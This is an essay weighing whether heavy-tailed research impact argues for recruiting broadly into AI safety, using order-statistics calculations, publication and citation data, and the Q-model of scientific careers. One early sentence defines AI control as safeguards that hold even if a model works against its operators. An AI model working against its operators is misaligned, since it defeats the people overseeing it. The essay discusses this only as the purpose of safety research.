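# Heavy-tailed research impact as an argument for recruiting broadly into AI safety

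## The argument and what it assumes

AI safety is the field that aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical work includes studying the internal workings of AI models (interpretability), testing models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), and designing safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its operators (control). Non-technical work includes policy and law. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that only a few dozen people worked full time on these risks in 2017, and more than a thousand did in 2025. Roughly 600 of those in the 2025 count did technical work and 500 did non-technical work. The count mainly covers staff of organisations that focus on AI safety, so it misses many academics.

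People usually enter the field in stages. Many begin with a short course, such as those run by BlueDot Impact, which has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Some go on to a fellowship, typically a few months of research under a mentor, in a programme such as MATS, which is among the best known. The next stage is a job at an AI company, non-profit, university or government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Places are scarce at the later stages. Research fellowship programmes expect to train around 2,000 people in 2026 but reject most applicants, and some jobs draw hundreds of applicants.

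Anyone who runs a course or a fellowship therefore has to decide how many people to invite and how many to admit. Broad recruiting means attracting many people, including those without strong credentials, and admitting more of them. The argument for it is that a few researchers seem to account for a large part of scientific progress and nobody knows in advance who they will be, so the field should take in many people because a larger intake will contain more of the exceptional few.

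Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. Impact is heavy-tailed: a small share of researchers accounts for a large share of the total.
2. Part of that spread belongs to the person and does not come from luck.
3. Nobody can reliably pick out the exceptional researchers beforehand.
4. New recruits come from a pool whose upper tail is about as good as that of the present field.
5. An extra entrant costs little and does little harm.
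6. The best work counts for more than the average work.

"Impact" here means how much a researcher's work advances the field's goal of reducing catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure it directly, and citations, prizes and ratings by colleagues are sometimes poor proxies for it. Each premise is a matter of degree, and some make others less plausible.

### What a heavy tail is

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are common enough that a small share of cases makes up a large share of the total. Two hypothetical research fields of 100 people each produce 2,800 units of impact a year, but the impact is divided differently among the people in each field.

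| | Even field | Heavy-tailed field |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 90 ordinary researchers | 27 | 10 |
| Each of 9 strong researchers | 36 | 100 |
| The single best researcher | 46 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Share of the best researcher | 1.6% | 36% |
| Share of the best ten | 13% | 68% |

The average is 28 units in both fields. It describes most people in the even field fairly well but nobody in the heavy-tailed field, where 90 of the 100 people each contribute about a third of the average and one person contributes 36 times the average. "Exceptional" in this example refers to that one person, the top 1%.

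Real distributions can fall between these two or outside them. Daniel and Todd (2021), in *How much does performance differ between people?*, warn against treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property. Looking back at completed work in many occupations, they found that the top 1% accounted for between 4% and over 80% of the total in the domains they call heavy-tailed, and for 3 to 3.7% in less complex jobs, such as cook or mail carrier. The difference between 3.7% and 4% has no practical meaning, so describing research as heavy-tailed is of little use without saying how heavy the tail is.

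A heavy tail also doesn't determine by itself how many people to recruit. Suppose each of the two imaginary fields adds another hundred people just like the first hundred. Expected output doubles in both fields, and the average newcomer adds 28 units. A recruiter who can't tell applicants apart and cares only about the expected total has the same reason to expand either field, though the outcome is less certain in the heavy-tailed one. If a programme admits people at random from a large pool with that field's proportions, the chance of getting no exceptional researcher is 82% with 20 people and 13% with 200. The shape of the tail affects the decision when the recruiter can tell people apart to some extent, or when the best work is worth more than the units it adds to total output.

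### Luck, talent and foresight

80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's short summary of the same review, uses the example of a lottery to show that results can differ enormously even when everyone has an equal chance beforehand. If research worked like a lottery, more entrants would still mean more winners, but each project would be a ticket, whoever worked on it. Ten extra projects by researchers who already know the field would provide as many chances as ten newcomers with one project each, and nobody would need training. Finding more winners would require finding more people only if part of the spread came from differences between people, as in premise 2.

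There are plausible reasons why it would. When several abilities multiply, moderate differences in each produce large differences in the product. Something similar happens when a project has many steps that must all succeed. A researcher who gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such projects, about three times the 12% finished by a researcher who gets each step right 90% of the time.

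This creates a difficulty for premise 3. The more the spread comes from people's lasting traits, the more of it should be visible in advance, in earlier work, examinations or a trial task. The argument needs differences that are real and lasting but hidden at admission, which is a demanding condition. Such differences may well exist. For example, judgement about which problems deserve years of effort may not show until someone has spent those years.

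Daniel and Todd distinguish performance measured afterwards from performance predicted by the best available methods. They conclude that predicted performance is heavy-tailed in science, where past citations forecast future citations and awards. They guess that the same is true of much other complex work, but call this debatable. The 80,000 Hours summary adds that the predicted tail is typically less heavy than past results suggest. To the extent that these conclusions are right, part of the tail can be predicted and premise 3 is false.

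### Why the same tail can support the opposite policy

Suppose the hundred members of the heavy-tailed field are applicants. A selector with perfect foresight admits the best ten, keeps 68% of the impact and saves the cost of training the other ninety. In the even field, the same policy would lose 87% of the impact. So if a selector can identify talent, a heavier tail is a stronger reason to admit few people. A selector who admits ten people at random gets 280 units on average, one tenth of the total, in either field. Actual selectors fall somewhere in between, so the accuracy of selection matters as much to the argument as the tail does.

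The opposite policy, recruiting narrowly, has a long history in the study of science. In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), Cole and Cole concluded from citation data that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries in physics rest. They tentatively suggested that science might train fewer people without slowing down. They accepted premise 1 but rejected premise 3, because they believed university departments can recognise applicants of high potential. Some people in AI safety likewise want to aim outreach only at the very best. Daniel and Todd say that more targeted outreach is likely better if someone can identify future high performers ahead of time.

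### Who comes next, and what they cost

Premise 4 concerns how the people already in a field differ from those whom extra recruiting would bring in. The earliest members of AI safety joined when it offered few jobs and little prestige, which may have selected for unusual independence of mind. Later entrants may be more ordinary. Suppose the chance that a newcomer to the imaginary field is exceptional falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. The average newcomer is then worth about 20 units instead of 28, a tolerable loss, but the field has to add 500 people instead of 100 to expect one who is exceptional.

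The pool could also improve. The few dozen people in the field in 2017 were partly those who happened to come across the subject, and most able scientists had never considered it. Some recruiting also reaches people who would not have competed for the existing places. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains writers to report on AI.

MATS lists three criticisms of rapid growth: that it produces more aspiring researchers than there are jobs or training places, that it contributes to AI progress by encouraging talented people who end up making systems more capable, and that it dilutes the field's thinking with naive or overly deferential views. MATS regards all three as real and important. The concern about capabilities is especially relevant to the heavy-tail argument because harm can be heavy-tailed too. One brilliant recruit who goes on to speed up the development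 of dangerous systems could do more harm than many useful colleagues do good.

80,000 Hours adds in its fieldbuilding guide that clumsy outreach can put off the most capable people, who often have high standards and good alternatives. It judges such harm to be much rarer than the benefits, based on experience rather than a count, and concedes that people who never joined are hard to survey.

The most ordinary downside of recruiting more people is the time spent mentoring them, and in a heavy-tailed field the loss is larger when the mentors are exceptional researchers. Experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers are in short supply. If the best researcher in the imaginary field spends 3% of a year on one newcomer, the field loses 30 units, slightly more than the average newcomer contributes in a year. Mentoring is still worthwhile if the newcomer stays for a decade, or if a merely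 competent researcher does the supervising. But premise 5 has to account for mentors' time as well as the stipend.

### Strong-link and weak-link problems

Individual pieces of work can combine in different ways. In a strong-link problem, the outcome depends on the best contribution, and poor contributions hardly matter. The search for a vaccine is an example, because one candidate that works makes up for forty that failed. In a weak-link problem, the outcome depends on the worst contribution. A dyke protects the land only as well as its lowest stretch does, so raising the highest stretch does not help. Some problems fall between the two and depend on the average contribution, as with the mass of routine studies that doctors rely on.

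Barriers to entry suit weak-link problems because they keep out the worst contributors. In a strong-link problem, the worst contributors would do little damage, and barriers may turn away an unconventional candidate who has the best idea. Premise 6 amounts to the claim that AI safety is a strong-link problem.

This is plausible for the search for new methods. If one group finds a way of training models that makes them reliably honest, other developers can copy it and drop the failed attempts. But the argument assumes that the field can recognise the best work when it appears. Most sciences eventually sort good ideas from bad, though this sometimes takes decades. AI safety may not have that long, and it has no agreed test of whether a method will still work on systems far more capable than present ones. Where the field sorts ideas badly, weak research can take attention and money from strong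 research.

Applying the methods is closer to a weak-link problem. A sound safeguard that four developers adopt does not protect anyone from a fifth who ignores it. An evaluator who wrongly clears a dangerous model does damage that excellent evaluations elsewhere do not undo. Much engineering and policy work needs many people and a good average level of skill. Premise 6 therefore fits exploratory research much better than certification or security, so the case for recruiting broadly into AI safety depends on the type of work.

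### How 80,000 Hours uses heavy tails

In its guide, 80,000 Hours recommends fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for AI safety and building the organisations that support them, as one of the most valuable careers in the area. Among its reasons is heavy-tailed talent. Because top performers are considerably more productive than their peers, 80,000 Hours argues, "we benefit disproportionately from enabling highly skilled people to get involved". This claim is about highly skilled people, not the number of people recruited. In the same passage, 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies can pay millions for such people, that only a small fraction of applicants for some safety jobs have what employers want, and that the gap between the best candidate and the second best is often significant. These points support efforts to find and persuade particular people, but they do not show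 that the field should admit a larger share of applicants.

Elsewhere the guide does use numbers, reporting that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time roles in AI safety. (This is hard to reconcile with a total of little more than a thousand for the whole field in 2025; either the guide defines a role more generously or the field has grown fast since then.) The guide calculates that if the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join, a team of seven people has produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. This calculation treats careers as interchangeable, which they are not if impact is heavy-tailed. In the imaginary field, a hundred careers are worth 2,800 units if they include the exceptional researcher and roughly 1,800 if they don't. The most exceptional alumni would quite possibly have joined the field anyway, in which case the courses made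 a difference mostly among the rest.

The 2021 summary by 80,000 Hours is more explicit about policy. It advises employers to invest heavily in both advertising and selection where performance is heavy-tailed and partly predictable. Advertising enlarges the pool of people who could be considered for a place, while selection limits how many are admitted. The six premises support a kind of broad recruiting that increases both the pool and the number admitted. A programme can therefore accept only the case for a larger pool, search very widely, and still turn nearly everyone away.

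## What probability theory says about recruiting more people

The simplest case is a programme that admits n people at random from a large pool, because the accuracy of its selection doesn't matter. Increasing n raises the chance that the group contains at least one exceptional person, the expected impact of its best member, and its expected total impact. These three quantities grow at very different rates, so the case for recruiting more people depends on which of them the field needs.

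### The chance of finding someone exceptional

Suppose "exceptional" means the top 1 in 1,000 of the pool, so the chance p that any one recruit is exceptional is 0.001. The chance that none of n recruits is exceptional is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is about 10% for 100 recruits, 63% for 1,000, 86% for 2,000 and 95% for 3,000.

The chance of recruiting at least one exceptional researcher rises steeply at first and then levels off. Growing a programme from 100 people to 200 nearly doubles the chance, from 10% to 18%, whereas growing it from 2,000 to 3,000 adds only nine percentage points. But the levelling off matters only if one exceptional researcher is enough. The expected number of exceptional recruits rises in proportion to the number of people recruited, from 0.1 at 100 people to 3 at 3,000. AI safety has many loosely related problems, so a second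 exceptional researcher would probably be worth nearly as much as the first, in which case the expected number is the better guide to the value of recruiting more people.

The formula does not depend on the shape of the distribution. One person in a thousand is in the top thousandth whether impact follows a bell curve or a far more unequal distribution, and a heavy tail changes only how much impact that person has.

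### The expected best

The best member of a group falls below a level x only if every member does. If n people are drawn at random from a pool, and F(x) is the share of the pool below x, this happens with probability F(x)^n. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) reviews what follows from this formula for different distributions.

Two heavy-tailed distributions are useful to compare with the bell curve. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of impact follows a bell curve, which happens when many independent factors multiply. Its "log deviation", σ, is the standard deviation of that logarithm. In a power law, the share of people whose impact exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. At α = 1.16, the top 20% of people account for 80% of the total impact. The table gives the expected impact of the best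 person in the pool as a multiple of the pool's average.

| Distribution of impact | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Growth of the best | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, mean 100, deviation 15 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.08-fold | 10-fold |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 8.2 | 17 | 2.0-fold | 10-fold |
| Power law, α = 2 | 8.9 | 28 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| Power law, α = 1.16 | 50 | 360 | 7.3-fold | 10-fold |

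Under the bell curve, the best of 100 people is expected to score 138 and the best of 1,000 to score 149, so adding 900 people raises the expected top score by 11 points. For large groups, the distance between the best and the mean grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n) standard deviations.

Under a power law, the highest impact among n people grows as n^(1/α). *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives a quick derivation. The highest impact should lie near the level that one person in n exceeds. If m is the lowest value in the distribution, the share of people above x is (m/x)^α. Setting this equal to 1/n and solving for x gives m·n^(1/α). With α = 2, for example, one person in 100 exceeds 10 times the minimum and one in 10,000 exceeds 100 times, so a hundredfold increase in the number of people raises the highest impact tenfold. Doubling the number of people raises it by 41%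 when α = 2 and by 82% when α = 1.16.

The log-normal lies in between. Each tenfold increase in the number of people multiplies the best researcher's impact by less than the one before: about 2.4 times from 10 people to 100, 2.0 times from 100 to 1,000, and 1.8 times from 1,000 to 10,000. A log-normal with σ = 1 and a power law with α = 2 give almost the same impact for the best of 100 people, but the best of 10,000 has about 30 times the average impact under the log-normal and 89 times under the power law. Records of a few hundred researchers are therefore a poor guide to what several thousand would bring. *Economies of Extremes* (De Treville, Petty and Wager, 2014) relays a warning from research on innovation that a log-normal often fits skewed data better because the data contain few extreme cases, and that people who rely on it then underestimate the tail.

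The n^(1/α) rule also tends to overstate the gains for small programmes. De Treville and colleagues simulated two pools of job candidates with the same mean, 1, and the same standard deviation, 0.2. One pool followed a bell curve and the other had a tail equivalent to α of about 3.3, for which the rule predicts that each doubling improves the best candidate by 23%. In the simulation, the improvement was 14% from 25 candidates to 50, and 20% from 1,600 to 3,200. The best of 25 candidates differed modestly between the pools, at 1.39 for the bell curve and 1.58 for the heavy tail, but the best of 3,200 were at 1.71 and 4.65.

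Expected values can mislead as well. With α = 1.16, the best person in a group of 1,000 has an expected impact of 360 times the average, but in half of such groups the best person has less than about 73 times the average. The expected value is much higher because a few groups contain an extreme outlier.

De Treville and colleagues applied their results to a venture-capital firm that had evaluated about 700 proposals, funded 35, and set aside another 66 promising ones for lack of time. The researchers estimated the tail from stock-market flotations, at the equivalent of α = 2.5, and calculated that evaluating the extra 66 would have raised the expected value of the 35 investments by 3.7%. The firm would still have made only 35 investments, so the result supports enlarging the applicant pool but not admitting more people.

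*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) says that the best idea depends not only on the number of ideas but also on their average quality, the spread in their quality, and the group's ability to recognise good ones. If the bell curve in the table had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 15, the expected best of 100 would be 150, slightly more than the expected best of 1,000 from the original pool. A recruiter might therefore gain more from a hundred people with unusually varied backgrounds than from a thousand similar ones. Recognising good ideas may be the harder part. In the paper's experiment, groups were poor at judging the quality of their own ideas, whether or not members had first worked alone.

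### Heavy tails and the expected total

Girotra and colleagues contrast innovation with manufacturing. Most organisations looking for a new product would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 decent ones, but a manufacturer wants 100 good units. If research impact simply adds up, as output does in a factory, the expected total is n times the average, so it doubles with the number of people, as it did in both imaginary fields. This holds for every distribution with a finite average. (A power law with α of 1 or less has none. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* puts wars and solar flares in that class, but its estimate for citations to scientific papers corresponds to an α of about 2.)

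The last two columns of the table show that with ten times as many people, the total grows tenfold in every row, while the best grows by less than that even under the heaviest tail. Someone who thinks that only the best work matters should therefore expect a smaller proportional return from extra recruits than someone who thinks that all work adds up. Training ten times as many people also costs roughly ten times as much, so the cost grows by more than the value of the best work.

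A heavy tail strengthens the case for recruiting more people only if the best work counts for more than its share of the total impact. Suppose the best researcher's impact is counted eleven times, once as part of the total and ten more times because everyone else builds on it. If one unit is the impact of an average recruit, growing from 100 people to 1,000 adds 1.0 units per extra recruit under the bell curve, 1.1 under the log-normal, 1.2 under the power law with α = 2, and 4.5 with α = 1.16. Without the ten extra counts, the figure would be exactly 1 in all four cases.

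Even giving the best work a lot of extra weight makes little difference to the value of recruiting more people unless the tail is extremely heavy. When the tail exponent α is near 2, that value depends mostly on what the average recruit contributes and only slightly on the chance of finding a better top researcher.

### Typical recruits and average recruits

Someone who judges a recruiting programme by its typical graduate will underrate it if impact is heavy-tailed, because the tail pulls the average above the median, the value that half the people exceed. For a log-normal distribution, this person underrates the programme by a factor of e^(σ²/2), the ratio of the average to the median, which is 1.65 at σ = 1 and 7.4 at σ = 2.

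The same thing happens with small groups. *Why Indexing Works* (Heaton, Polson and Witte, 2015) illustrates it with an index of five shares, four of which return 10% and one 50%, so the index returns 18%. An investor who buys one or two of the shares can choose among 15 portfolios, and ten of them leave out the 50% share and earn 10%. A portfolio picked at random therefore matches the index on average but has a two-in-three chance of returning less.

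Training cohorts should behave similarly. A programme might draw cohorts of 20 at random from a large pool with the same proportions as the imaginary heavy-tailed field, where the average is 28 units. About 73% of those cohorts would average less than 28, and the median cohort would average 19. With cohorts of 200, only about 53% would average less than 28.

A funder who reviews a small programme after one or two cohorts will therefore usually see results below its true average. Patience is reasonable, but the same argument could excuse any mediocre programme, since a disappointing record fits both a poor programme and a good one that has not yet had its outlier. A programme with one famous graduate may also only have been lucky. Comparing small programmes by their results requires many cohorts, or measures that depend less on one person.

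### How heavy a "heavy tail" is

Mathematicians class every log-normal distribution as heavy-tailed, because its tail eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. This has little bearing on recruitment, because the difference may only become noticeable in groups far larger than any programme could assemble. The top 1%'s share of total impact is more informative. For a log-normal, it equals Φ(σ − 2.326), where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below z. This follows from a formula in *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019), a paper on measuring inequality.

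| Log deviation σ | Average divided by median | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 37% |
| 3 | 90 | 75% |

With σ = 0.1, the top 1% do barely more than 1% of the work, which is too little to justify organising recruitment around them. The row for σ = 0.5 is within the range that Daniel and Todd report for cooks and mail carriers, whose work they do not class as heavy-tailed. With σ = 3, the top 1% do three quarters of the work. So even if research output is the product of several abilities, the best recruitment policy depends on σ, which can only be estimated from data.

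A split close to 20/80 is also weak evidence of a power law. Hippeläinen (2026), in *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule*, calculates that inputs whose yields fall off along an exponential or bell-shaped curve can produce splits between roughly 15/85 and 29/71. Even a real power law doesn't imply that people differ in ability. Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, construct models in which equally able people end up with power-law outcomes by chance.

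### When later recruits come from a different pool

All the calculations so far take premise 4 for granted, because they assume that the thousandth recruit comes from the same distribution as the first. De Treville and colleagues offer a simple correction for cases where later recruits are less likely to be exceptional. If the new pool has the same α but 25% fewer people at every high level, then 100 people from it count as 75 from the original. They apply this to a large organisation that received 500 applications for one post. The personnel department rejected half of them, and the hiring director spent more than 20 hours rereading the rejected files because he or she worried that the department had missed strong candidates. The director guessed that the best of 500 applicants would perform twice as well as the best of 50, which implies an α of about 3.3. If the rejected half were as good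 as the rest, rereading it would raise the expected best by 23%. If rejected applicants were 90% less likely to be top candidates, the 250 files would count as only 25 and the gain would be 3%, which would hardly justify the time.

Recruiting from a pool with lower average impact can reduce the chance of finding an exceptional person by more than the drop in the average suggests. Suppose impact is log-normal with σ = 1, and new recruits have the same σ but a median, and therefore a mean, 39% lower. Only about 1 in 6,000 of them reaches the level that 1 in 1,000 of the original pool reached, so the programme needs about six times as many people for the same chance of recruiting someone at that level. If the first 100 people come from the original pool and the next 900 from the weaker one, the chance that at least one reaches that level is about 22%, compared with 63% if all 1,000 came from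 the original pool.

A wider spread can reverse this. If the new recruits have the lower median but a σ of 1.3, about 1 in 350 of them reaches the exceptional level. That is nearly three times the original rate, even though their average impact is still 14% lower. This is perhaps the best theoretical case for recruiting people without strong credentials, but it requires evidence that their impact varies more, and a lower average is not evidence of that.

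The argument from exceptional people is weakest if the new pool has a thinner tail. Suppose impact follows a power law with α = 2 in the original pool and α = 3 in the new one, with the same minimum. It then takes about 32 new recruits to match one original recruit at the level that 1 in 1,000 of the original pool exceeds, and 100 at the level that 1 in 10,000 exceeds. No fixed discount can correct for this, because the number needed keeps growing as the talent gets rarer. The expected total suffers much less, since the average new recruit in this example still has three quarters of the impact of the average original recruit.

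## How unequal scientific output is, and how much of it is due to the scientist

Evidence about the tail of research impact comes from things people can count, mainly papers and citations. These counts clearly show that scientific output is unequal. It is much harder to establish that the inequality is due to the scientists themselves, as premise 2 requires.

### Counts of papers

Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician, published the classic count of papers per author in 1926. To determine "the part which men of different calibre contribute to the progress of science", he took the 6,891 authors whose surnames began with A or B from an index of the chemical literature for 1907 to 1916, and another 1,325 people from a history of physics. In both groups, the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with a single paper, about 25 had two, 11 had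 three and one had ten. Nearly 60% of the authors had only one paper.

Lotka's law implies a very heavy tail. If the number of authors with exactly n papers falls as 1/n², the share with more than n papers falls roughly as 1/n, which is a power law with α = 1. Such a distribution has no finite average, so the pattern must stop holding above some number of papers, and the share written by the top authors depends on that number. If the most prolific author has 100 papers, the top 1% of authors write about 19% of all papers and the top 10% write 55%. If the most prolific author has 1,000 papers, the top 1% write 38%.

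Modern counts are somewhat less extreme. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, studied 144,314 Polish scientists who published 433,546 articles between 1992 and 2021. Their earlier work found that the top 1% of Polish scientists produced about 10% of the country's research and the top 10% about half, with little change over three decades. In an earlier comparison of 11 European countries, Kwiek found that the top 10% also wrote about half of the publications.

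The new study weighted each article by the rank of its journal, so that an article in a journal at the 95th percentile counted about five times as much as one at the 50th. On this measure, the top 10% in each discipline usually accounted for between a third and somewhat more than half of the output. Concentration rose from the 1990s to the mid-2000s and then stayed high. It was highest in fields such as pharmacology and medicine and lower in mathematics and computer science.

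Kwiek and Roszka argue that access to leading journals sets the top group apart. In 2016–2021, the top 10% of computer scientists placed on average 46% of their articles in the top tenth of journals, compared with 28% for everyone else. Some of this gap follows from the method, because the study weighted articles by journal and those weights also determined who counted as a top performer. The study also gives every co-author full credit for an article, which favours people who work in large teams. Because it picks a new top 10% for each six-year period, persistent concentration doesn't mean the same people stayed at the top.

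The largest claim about unequal performance comes from a personnel psychology paper, O'Boyle and Aguinis's *The Best and the Rest* (2012), which challenges the common assumption that job performance follows a bell curve. Its 198 samples cover 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The 490,185 researchers came from 54 fields, and each had published at least once in one of their field's five leading journals between January 2000 and June 2009. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted each researcher's articles in those journals and fitted both a bell curve and a power law to the counts. The power law fitted better in all 54 fields, and its average misfit was almost two billion times smaller.

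However, a bell curve was bound to fit badly, because it is symmetrical and in counts of this kind most people are at or near the minimum, which in this sample was one article. The result therefore shows that the counts are skewed, but not that they follow a power law, since a log-normal might have fitted just as well. It also doesn't give the top 1%'s share of the articles.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme results may have come from the choice of measures. They list seven conditions a measure must meet to support conclusions about the distribution of performance, including that it must reflect behaviour, combine many behaviours and cover the full range of performers. A count of articles in five elite journals leaves out everyone who never published there, and it depends on editors' decisions as well as authors' work.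 O'Boyle and Aguinis reasonably avoided the usual alternative, supervisors' ratings, because employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve, which would hide any heavy tail.

### Counts of citations

Citations at least show whether anyone used a paper. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) counted the citations each paper by 2,887 physicists received in its first ten years. The counts are fitted well by a log-normal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1.05, in which the most cited 1% of papers receive about 10% of all citations. Only 5% of the physicists ever wrote a paper that reached 200 citations within ten years.

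Other researchers fit citations with a power law instead of a log-normal. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, points out that on logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line and a log-normal is a parabola, which has an extra parameter and so will always fit better. Simkin considers the difference unimportant for explaining why most papers receive few citations and a few receive thousands. The difference does matter for predicting what a much larger intake of researchers would produce.

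A share of about 10% for the top 1% is near the lower end of the range Daniel and Todd found for heavy-tailed domains. If impact had the same distribution as these counts, recruiting ten times as many people would roughly double the impact of the best recruit.

### How small differences in quality become large differences in citations

A paper's citation count depends partly on earlier citations to it and to its author's other work. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. Later writers extended the idea to cumulative advantage in general. A well-known paper is easier to find, so it attracts more citations. Its author then finds it easier to get grants, students and a good position, which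 help to produce the next paper.

There is good evidence that early success leads to further success. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) found that applicants who narrowly won a research grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly missed it. Since the two groups were about equally good to begin with, most of the later gap must come from the first grant. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) isolated a similar effect in an experiment with music. More than 14,000 people listened to unknown songs and could download them. Some also saw how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. Popularity was more unequal in the groups that saw these counts, and different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but quality was a poor guide to how the rest did.

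Cumulative advantage should make a generation of scientists more unequal as it ages. Allison and Stewart (1974) found signs of this in the productivity of American scientists. But the process needs time, so it can't explain why scientists already differ at the beginning of their careers. Some sociologists attribute those early differences to a "sacred spark", a drive or talent that a few people have from the start.

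Citations can also be very unequal without any feedback, because a paper costs almost nothing to copy. *The Economics of Superstars* (Rosen, 1981) explains the general principle. Everyone can read the best textbook, so few people will buy the tenth-best even if it is nearly as good, whereas a cook can serve only so many people, which leaves plenty of customers for the second-best cook in town. Citations work similarly when readers need only one reference for a method or result. If one method is 5% more accurate than another, most readers will use and cite the better one.

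The researcher who developed the better method may then have twenty times as many citations, but without that researcher the field would have lost only 5% in accuracy. Citations can therefore have a much heavier tail than impact. But where a safeguard either works or fails, a small advantage in quality can make as large a difference to impact as it does to citations, or a larger one.

### The Q-model

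Sinatra and colleagues compared papers by the same person to separate the scientist's effect from luck. They selected physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years. Then they looked at where each physicist's most cited paper fell among their papers in order of publication.

A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale had made him retire. Physicists tend to publish their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they publish most of their papers then. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts within each career, the timing of the most cited paper looked the same as in the real data.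 They call this the random-impact rule, and they also found it in six other disciplines.

Despite the rule, success in physics does not seem to be purely a lottery. Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which all papers by all physicists are random draws from one distribution, so that people differ only in how many papers they write. The best papers of prolific physicists had more citations than the extra draws could explain. Physicists whose other papers did well also had more successful best papers, which the model does not predict.

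They therefore added one number for each scientist, Q. In the resulting Q-model, the number of citations c that a paper receives in ten years is

c = Q × p,

where p is the paper's luck. Every paper gets a fresh value of p from a distribution that is the same for everyone, while Q stays the same throughout a career. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log c = log Q + log p. To estimate Q, Sinatra and colleagues average the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtract the field's average of log p, and take the exponential. Because the average is over logarithms, one famous paper barely changes it. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5.

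Adding Q alone made the model fit the data that the lottery could not explain. Q was also fairly stable over a career. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the change in Q between the first and second halves of their careers was within the range expected by chance.

Sinatra and colleagues conclude that hard work can't make up for a low Q. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 needs at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, while a physicist with a Q of 10 can expect one with 250 citations from the same number of papers. Doubling the number of papers adds about 7 citations to the first physicist's most cited paper and more than 50 to the second's. But both are extreme cases, since the fitted distribution puts about one physicist in 20 below a Q of 1.2 and only one in 700 above 10.

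Later studies have both supported and qualified the model. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, found that the random-impact rule holds for film-makers, musicians and authors as well as in more than a dozen sciences. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirms it for the wider population of scientists but not for faculty in the years around tenure, when their incentives change. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) presents evidence that people's best works cluster together, as if their typical performance rose for a while. A fixed Q does not account for such periods. A recruiter who judges someone by a recent run of successes may therefore be seeing a temporary peak.

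### How much of the spread is personal

In the Q-model, the variance of log c is the variance of log Q, which reflects the scientist, plus the variance of log p, which reflects luck that varies from paper to paper. Sinatra and colleagues estimated these variances at 0.21 and 0.93 for their physicists, so the scientist accounts for 18% of the variance in log c and luck for the other 82%.

Janosov and colleagues fitted the same model to many fields and got much higher personal shares. The table gives some of their results, with the original estimate for physics in the first row.

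| Field | Variance of log Q | Variance of log p | Personal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, Sinatra and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.93 | 18% |
| Physics, Janosov and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.45 | 46% |
| Theoretical computer science | 0.43 | 0.46 | 48% |
| Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.43 | 47% |
| Biology | 0.43 | 0.52 | 46% |
| Space science and astronomy | 0.37 | 0.46 | 45% |
| Psychology | 0.74 | 2.01 | 27% |
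| Film directors | 0.43 | 0.47 | 48% |
| Book authors | 0.40 | 0.48 | 45% |

Apart from psychology, the personal share in the sciences lies between 45% and 48%. Oddly, fields as different as film and astronomy agree closely, while two estimates for physics differ by a factor of two and a half. The physics samples differ, because Janosov and colleagues used a database that covers far more journals and required ten papers but not a 20-year career. A broader sample could well contain larger differences between people, but it is hard to see why luck would vary only half as much. The model also assumes that Q and p are unrelated, but Janosov and colleagues' fit for physics has a small negative covariance between them (−0.046). It seems safest to treat 18% and 46% as the ends of a plausible range.

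If 18% of the spread is personal, a paper that only just reaches the top 1 in 1,000 by citations has an author whose Q is, on average, at about the 91st percentile. If 46% is personal, that average rises to about the 98th percentile. Outstanding papers would therefore come mostly from good physicists who had a lucky project under the first estimate, and mostly from exceptional physicists under the second.

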